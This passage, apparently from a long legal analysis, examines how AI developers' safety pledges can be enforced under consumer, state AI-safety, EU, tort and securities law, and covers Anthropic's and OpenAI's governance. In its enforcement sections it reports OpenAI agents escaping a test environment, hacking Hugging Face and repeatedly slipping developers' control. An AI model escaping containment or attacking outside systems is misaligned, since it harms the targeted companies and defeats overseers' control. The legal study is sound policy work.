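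Texas and Oregon have since sued OpenAI as well. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that Texas accuses the company of releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon sued on 17 November, claiming losses to the state of at least $2.035 billion, a figure that depends on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it.

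No court appears to have decided whether any of these allegations is true. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. The one notable ruling came in September, when a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had deceived anyone (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The states did have a recent success against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media.

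Most of the claims concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, rather than the catastrophic risks that most safety pledges address. Zweifel-Keegan's list of Arizona's claims includes none that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling those risks. The claim about hidden hacking incidents is the closest. Alabama is pursuing a similar theory, and its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether the hacking during its tests violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of states had also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it could run them responsibly.

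A weakness of the theory is that the companies OpenAI's agents attacked were not necessarily customers whom OpenAI had misled. The states would have to show that people chose ChatGPT partly because they believed OpenAI kept its experiments under control. A jury will find a suicidal teenager's chat logs easier to understand than this argument. The suits therefore show that states will use consumer law forcefully against an AI developer, but not yet that the law can enforce a catastrophic-risk pledge.

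### The FTC and the president's own laboratory

If the developer became part of a federal agency, the FTC would almost certainly lose its power to act against it. Section 5 covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and courts presume that Congress does not mean the government when it writes "person". The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), holding that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use a procedure for challenging patents. In 1990, an appeals court blocked the FTC from overriding state restrictions on optometrists, holding that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the FTC Act. Congress specifically extended section 5's ban on deception to the Postal Service in 2006, which suggests that the ban does not cover other federal agencies.

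If the developer remained a company, the FTC would keep its legal power, but the president could decide whether the agency used it. Congress had designed the FTC to resist such pressure, with five commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the president may fire commissioners at will. According to the Court's official summary, the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

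Suppose the government held a golden share in the developer in the test case, and the president had pressed for the early release. An FTC commissioner who wanted to sue over the false statement would be challenging a decision by the president, who could fire them. The FTC also has few commissioners left. In October 2026, it voted 2–0 to order nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

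Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reported. The majority answered that voters can hold a president responsible for what the agencies do. That check works poorly for a secret breach, because voters cannot punish a president over a missing test they have never heard about.

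Presidential control does not always make an agency lenient. The FTC opened its current investigation under a chairman who works closely with the White House, and a president who distrusted a developer's managers might encourage a case against them. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency settled air-pollution claims against the TVA, a federal corporation, which agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and spend billions of dollars on cleaner plants. But Congress had required federal facilities to follow the clean-air laws, and it has set no such general requirement for section 5.

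### State attorneys general after a takeover

State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so they would be the obvious officials to bring suits against a government-controlled developer. But intergovernmental immunity would stop them if the developer had become part of the government. Florida once tried to block the US Department of Agriculture from distributing fertiliser to the state's farmers because the bags lacked state inspection stamps. In *Mayo v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not impose its inspection rules on a federal programme. A state demand that a federal laboratory submit its models to outside testers would probably fail for the same reason.

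Making the developer a government corporation would not help the states much. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal plants, including the TVA's power stations, to get state air-pollution permits. Congress removed that obstacle for air pollution in 1977 but has not done so for consumer protection, except in special cases such as the Postal Service.

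### Suits by customers and competitors

The misrepresentation exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act would block most customers' claims for damages against a federal agency, and it covers careless mistakes as well as lies. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal.

Someone injured by the model might do better to sue over the failure to test it than over the false statement. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), Onilea Neal had bought a defective house with a federal loan and alleged that officials had failed to supervise its construction properly. The Court let her sue because the duty to supervise with care was separate from anything the officials had told her.

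The injured person would still face the government's immunity for policy judgements, which defeated the claims of people living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows when that immunity does not apply. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required, and had approved a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Court unanimously let the suit go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific, mandatory rule.

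The legal status of the pledge would therefore matter a great deal. If a binding regulation or policy barred a federal laboratory's staff from releasing a model without outside testing, *Berkovitz* would help the injured person. If the laboratory had made the promise only in a press release, the government could argue that skipping the test was a policy choice. The government could also repeal a binding rule before the release. The injured person would also have to show that outside testing would have prevented the harm, and that state law would make a private company liable for the same carelessness.

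A competitor has a better chance of suing over the false statement itself. The Lanham Act, the 1946 federal trademark statute, also lets businesses sue over false advertising. In 1999 Congress waived the government's immunity from suits under the Act (15 U.S.C. 1122). The waiver covers federal agencies and companies acting for the government with its consent. It allows the same remedies as against a private defendant, including injunctions, the defendant's profits and up to three times the plaintiff's losses.

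A federal agency might sell a chatbot and falsely advertise that outsiders had tested it. A rival that had paid for real testing and lost customers to the cheaper federal product could then ask a court to stop the claim and award damages. Courts have rarely had occasion to apply the Lanham Act's waiver of federal immunity to false advertising by the government, but its wording covers any violation of the Act.

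In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited false-advertising suits under the Lanham Act to plaintiffs who have lost sales or commercial reputation, which excludes ordinary customers. The false claim must also appear in commercial advertising or promotion. A statement on a subscription page would qualify, but a technical report or testimony to Congress probably would not. A military programme that sells nothing has no advertising to challenge. A rival that hoped to win federal contracts might also hesitate to sue the government.

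### Which claims survive each form of control

The table applies these rules to the test case, assuming Congress would copy the 2008 mortgage law for a conservatorship and add no new permission to sue.

| Form of control | FTC | State attorneys general | Customers | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders or contracts | Survives | Survives, but a state probably cannot block federal work | Survives | Survives |
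| Minority stake or golden share | Survives in law, but depends on the president | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Conservatorship | Survives in law, but depends on the president | Weakens: probably no fines or orders against the conservator | Survives for damages | Survives for damages |
| Government corporation | Probably lapses | Probably lapses | Mostly lapses, unless Congress copies the TVA's exemption from the Tort Claims Act | Survives for commercial products |
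| Agency or military programme | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses, except for some injuries | Survives only if the agency advertises a product |

A developer that took orders or contracts from the government could still face a state suit over its false statement, because general consumer laws also apply to federal contractors. A state would have more trouble getting an injunction like the one Florida wants. California banned private companies from running immigration detention centres, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the ban probably violated the Constitution because it gave the state power over a federal programme. An order stopping a contractor from building a model for the Pentagon would be open to the same objection. The contractor might also be able to move the case to federal court, away from the local juries the states are seeking.

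Under a conservatorship, the president would probably control both the regulator and the developer. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire the head of the agency that runs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. After *Slaughter*, the president can also fire the FTC's commissioners.

Whether section 5 of the FTC Act applies to a government corporation could depend on how Congress set up the corporation. The Act covers only corporations that do business for their own profit or their members' profit, and a corporation with a public mission, like the TVA, does not easily fit that description. If the government instead bought most of the shares in an existing developer and kept running it for profit, the FTC would have a much stronger argument that section 5 still applied.

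## State and European laws on published safety frameworks

Consumer-protection law punishes a developer for misleading people about a pledge, but not for breaking it. California and New York also require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they manage the worst risks of their models, and can penalise them for departing from it. The developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain. The European Union instead sets safety duties in the law itself and can fine developers that fail to meet them.

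### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the law. The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

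SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, such as when a model becomes dangerous and how the company prevents its theft. Another topic is the use of outside assessors, where the developer must describe its approach but does not have to use any. In the test case, SB 53 would therefore make the promise of outside testing binding only if the developer had written it into its framework.

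The law also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer in the test case would have to admit that no outsiders had tested the model, or lie about it.

The law separately bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The managers in the test case knew that the test never happened, so they could not use that exception. The law also does not define "materially" by whether a statement affects what customers buy, so the argument that nobody chooses a chatbot for its outside testing would help the developer less.

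Only the state attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The test case would probably involve two violations, the untested release and the false statement, and perhaps a third if the published summary was also false. The maximum for three violations would be $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. A company racing a competitor might simply pay the penalty. The law does not give the attorney general a way to stop the release.

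A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could arguably delete the promise of outside testing, release the model the next day and tell the public about the change three weeks later, provided it said nothing false in the meantime.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

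| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
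| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups it with the other two and describes their shared requirements as an emerging consensus that Congress should adopt. OpenAI's proposed federal version would also require a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer follows its framework, which SB 53 does not require.

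### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not put in place the extra safeguards that its own framework required to prevent such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

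Critics replied that the wording was clear, and that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case. The dispute shows a weakness in laws that let a company write its own rules, since the company can write them loosely and then defend itself with the reading that suits it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, but must not break it or lie about it.

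In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law's definitions, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen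 SB 53 after the hack*.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The front page of its complaint cites two older laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping, and broke its own internal policies. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

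These older laws give the state more options than SB 53. They don't require that anyone has died, and they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

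That month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue, and the Unfair Competition Law lets them sue only if they have lost money or property, which may be hard to show for groups that were not hacked.

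### Federal attempts to pre-empt the state laws

Congress can pre-empt a state law by passing a federal law that displaces it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)), and Congress left the provision out.

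President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the state laws conflict with the Constitution or existing federal statutes. The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into whether it could pre-empt state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed the inquiry (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

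OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress adopt the requirements that the state laws share, make federal evaluation of the most capable models mandatory before release, and in exchange pre-empt state laws on the same risks. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law, and in November 2026 Ziosi described choices that California still had to make in implementing SB 53.

A takeover would make pre-emption matter much more. If Congress displaced the state laws, federal officials would be the main enforcers of published frameworks, and they would answer to the president who controlled the developer. Under OpenAI's version of pre-emption, federal evaluators could recommend changes but not block a release.

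### The state laws after a takeover

Even a takeover that stops short of ownership could weaken SB 53, because the law makes three allowances for the federal government. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer may also redact parts of its published documents to protect national security, though it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

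If the Pentagon ordered a model under a contract that barred the developer from showing it to outsiders, the developer could skip the outside testing its framework promised without violating SB 53. California could still seek a penalty if the developer falsely announced that outsiders had tested the model, because the contract would be unlikely to require the announcement.

If the developer became a federal agency, intergovernmental immunity would block SB 53 unless Congress had waived it in very clear words. In *Hancock v. Train*, Congress had told federal facilities to comply with state air-pollution requirements to the same extent as anyone else, and the facilities accepted Kentucky's emission limits. The Supreme Court still held that they did not need Kentucky's permits, because Congress had not clearly said that "requirements" included permits. No comparable statute tells federal agencies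 to obey state AI laws, so the case for applying SB 53 to one would be weaker than Kentucky's.

State law applies more readily to private companies that work for the government, as long as the state treats them like everyone else. In 2018, Washington State made it easier for sick workers from the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation by presuming that their jobs had caused certain illnesses. The law covered only people who worked there for the federal government, mostly through contractors. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in *United States v. Washington* (2022) because Congress had let states apply their ordinary compensation laws on federal land but had not clearly allowed them to single out federal work for a heavier burden.

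SB 53 should pass this test because it covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, whether or not they work for the government. If the federal government bought a minority stake in OpenAI, the company would still be a private developer, and California could still penalise it for breaking its framework. But a legislature alarmed by the purchase could not safely impose stricter rules on government-backed developers without applying them to private rivals too.

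A takeover could also end a developer's duty under SB 53 to keep a safety framework. If the developer stopped selling to the public and worked only for the military on a smaller budget, its revenue could fall below $500 million, and it would no longer count as a large developer the following year.

### The European Union's AI Act

European penalties are much larger. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any provider that sells general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion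 in revenue could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

Providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Its safety chapter comes closer to the test case than any American law. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. They also write a safety framework, but send it to the Commission's AI Office and publish at most a summary. The code is voluntary, so the Commission would fine a developer for failing in its duties under the Act. It could also fine a developer for giving it false information about the testing. If a developer made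 a false statement only to the public, European consumer law would apply.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that developers or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. After a takeover, a developer that worked only for the Pentagon would be outside the Act, but if it also sold a chatbot to European customers, that product would still have to meet the Act's requirements. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, so on paper it would cover a US federal agency that sold a model in Europe.

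### Fining a foreign state

The EU treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable through national courts against "persons other than States". If the US government owned shares in a developer, the developer would still be a company, and European authorities could seize its money and property in Europe. State ownership did not protect Singapore Airlines, which is majority-owned by Singapore's state investment company, from a €74.8 million Commission fine in 2017 for its part in an air-freight cartel. If a US agency ran the developer itself, the Commission could not collect a fine this way.

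Another obstacle would be foreign-state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally do not hear claims against another country's government. Most Western countries make an exception for commercial activity, so a government can be sued there over something it sells as a business would, but it keeps its immunity when it exercises governmental powers.

US law gives companies majority-owned by a foreign state the same immunity as the state, except for claims based on commercial activity in the United States. It is often difficult to decide which activity a claim is based on. Carol Sachs, a Californian, bought a European rail pass online from a travel agent in Massachusetts, then lost both legs when she fell onto the tracks while boarding a train at Innsbruck station in Austria. She sued the state-owned Austrian railway in an American court, arguing that the sale of the pass brought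 her claim within the exception. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected her argument because the wrong she complained of happened on a platform in Austria.

A false claim about an AI model would fit the exception better. If a French state-owned developer falsely told American subscribers that outsiders had tested its chatbot, that claim would be part of the sale. Someone injured by the chatbot in the United States would also have a stronger case than Sachs, because the exception extends to commercial acts abroad that directly affect the United States. European courts apply their own rules to American agencies, but many also distinguish commercial acts from governmental ones.

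Winning the case does not guarantee payment, because courts protect a state's non-commercial property even when the state has lost its immunity from the lawsuit. In 2012 a hedge fund with unpaid Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship. About ten weeks later, an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it. A creditor of a US AI agency could try to seize its subscription income in Europe, but not an American embassy or warship. If the agency sold nothing in Europe, a court there would have little to seize.

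## Shareholders and directors

Investors can sue over a broken safety pledge without waiting for a regulator, even if the developer made it in a document that no law requires. But they sue to protect their investment, so their suits help the public only when breaking a pledge costs the company money.

American law gives investors three main ways to sue. People who paid too much for shares because of a false statement can sue for securities fraud. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, for failing to oversee the company. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit, can sue if the directors ignore that purpose.

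### False statements to investors

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule under it forbid lying to investors. An investor who sues has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something a reasonable investor would care about, and that the share price fell because the truth came out. Only people who bought or sold shares can sue. They need not have read the statement, because courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company says in public.

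Companies have paid large settlements over their safety claims. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that its mines had a better accident record than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 miners at its Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors alleged that Massey had under-reported accidents, and they won a $265 million settlement. The Brazilian mining company Vale reported that all its dams had certificates of stability. In 2019 one of them collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC, which can bring its own cases, alleged that Vale had obtained certificates fraudulently, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

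In the test case, the claim that outsiders had tested the model resembles Vale's claim about its dams, because it is specific and the managers knew it was false. Vaguer assurances rarely support a suit. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and regulators then found serious violations. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court held that the assurance was too generic for investors to rely on.

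Investors might find it easier than customers to show that outside testing mattered, since a release that leads to a fine or a lost hospital contract reduces profits. But if the share price held steady when the false statement was exposed, they would have no claim, however dangerous the release. If the price of a $1.1 trillion company fell by 5%, its shareholders would lose $55 billion on paper. Only those who had bought after the false statement could recover anything, but even a small fraction of that sum would far exceed the roughly $3 million that California could seek under SB 53.

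Since 1995, investors suing for securities fraud in the US have had to set out facts that strongly suggest intent before they can see any of the company's documents, so they usually need a whistleblower or a news report first. Courts have dismissed a little under half of these class actions, and nearly all the others have settled, often for a few cents per dollar of loss. Fewer than 1% reach a verdict. Elon Musk lost one such trial, against Twitter's investors, and has appealed, according to Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*.

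### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic priced them at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

People who buy shares in such an offering have a stronger claim under the Securities Act of 1933, because they do not have to prove that anyone lied on purpose. If the prospectus contains a false statement about something important, the company is liable, and so are its directors unless they show that they checked carefully. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that people who buy later on the open market must show that their own shares came from the offering the prospectus covered. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in its offering, but existing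 holders can sell about 3.6 billion others before the usual waiting period ends, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). As those shares mix, fewer buyers will be able to prove which kind they own.

The prospectus also gives investors few safety promises to enforce. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also doubts whether the whole insurance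 industry could cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

These warnings protect Anthropic, because an investor who lost money after a dangerous release could hardly claim surprise. They would not protect a company that described a problem as possible when it knew the problem had already happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not tell investors and kept referring them to general warnings about such flaws. An appeals court let the investors' lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. In the test case, a prospectus warning that outside testing might not always be possible would not excuse a developer that had already skipped it.

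Anthropic also warns that its own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Fear of such suits could make a listed developer less candid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the prospectus already plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

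### Suing the directors

In a derivative suit, any money the directors pay goes to the company, so the shareholder who sues gains only indirectly. The standard for failures of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. The case concerned a health-care company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors illegally for referrals. Under the standard, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they knowingly ignore its reports, but not if they are merely careless. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

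Courts dismiss most oversight suits early. The ones that survive tend to involve deaths and a board that paid almost no attention to safety. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream made people ill and killed three of them. The company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed, and the parties settled for $60 million. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

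A shareholder would struggle to show that Anthropic's board has no oversight system, because it has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In the test case, the shareholder would have to show that directors knew about the missing test and let the release or the false statement go ahead. Delaware helps somewhat by letting shareholders with credible evidence of wrongdoing inspect the board's minutes and papers before they sue.

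Shareholders would also have to show that directors did something worse than take a business risk. Delaware gives boards wide freedom to take such risks, but not to break the law. In a 2011 ruling on Massey's board, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Breaking a voluntary pledge is usually legal, but if SB 53 requires the developer to keep it, a director who knowingly approves the breach is letting the company break the law. So is a director who knowingly approves a false statement that violates consumer law.

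Facebook's shareholders used a similar argument when they sued its directors for letting the company violate a 2012 FTC order, a violation that had led to the $5 billion payment. The defendants settled for $190 million in 2025, after the trial began. A regulator's case against a company can therefore lead to a second case against the people in charge, who lose little money when only the company is fined.

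### Enforcing the public benefit purpose

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Before Anthropic listed, plaintiffs would have needed shares worth about $22 billion at the offering price. After it listed, they needed only $2 million worth, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its investors would still need 2%, or about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

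Delaware courts have decided hardly any of these suits, and the law favours the directors. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that no sensible person would approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict do not owe damages for getting the balance wrong, so a plaintiff would mainly seek a court order.

In the test case, directors who had discussed the missing test and decided that speed mattered more would probably win. Shareholders would have a better argument if the directors had never considered the missing test. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results.

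The benefit purpose is more useful to directors who want to keep a costly pledge. Anthropic tells investors that pursuing that purpose could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A shareholder who sued the board for postponing a profitable release to finish testing would have very little chance of winning.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

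Shareholders who cannot win in court can usually try to vote the directors out, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot, because the company has five classes of shares with very different voting rights.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other owners | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% on general matters |
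| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Special matters only |

The co-founders own only about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But they decide who fills the board seats that the Trust does not control, by voting on how to use the Class F share. Each has one vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so no single founder controls the share.

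In 2023 the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose one of Anthropic's five directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now chooses a majority and can remove the directors it has chosen, though it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. In the test case, the trustees could replace four directors without proving anything to a judge, but it is uncertain whether they would. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

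*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. The structure makes it easier for the board to resist investors, whether they want it to drop an expensive pledge or keep one. Outside shareholders can still bring a derivative suit, because that right does not depend on how many votes they have.

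### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
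- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than an ordinary benefit purpose because a public official can go to court to enforce them without owning shares. None of them requires outside testing, though. In the test case, the committee could have stopped the release, but deciding that the model was safe enough would not by itself have broken the conditions.

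Private individuals have had less success in holding OpenAI to its founding promises. Elon Musk, who gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders "stole a charity". He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026 a jury found in under two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The time limit was three years for the charity claim and two for the unjust enrichment claim, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

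Musk testified that he waited to sue because he believed Altman's reassurances. Investors who believe a developer's false claim about testing could also wait too long. They must sue for securities fraud within two years of when they discovered the facts, or should have, and no later than five years after the false statement. If the developer hid the missing test for those five years, they could no longer sue it for that fraud.

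### If the government buys the whole company

If a government buys the whole company, no outside shareholders remain. Delaware lets people pursue a derivative suit only while they own shares, a rule its Supreme Court applied to mergers in *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984). The purchase would therefore normally end any oversight suit already under way, and the government would acquire the right to sue along with the company. Former shareholders could at most argue that the government had paid too little because it ignored the value of the suit.

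People who had lost money on their shares because of a lie told before the takeover would keep their fraud claims, since the loss was their own. They would still need a solvent defendant, and the developer might have little left to pay them if the government bought its models and hired its staff without buying the company itself.

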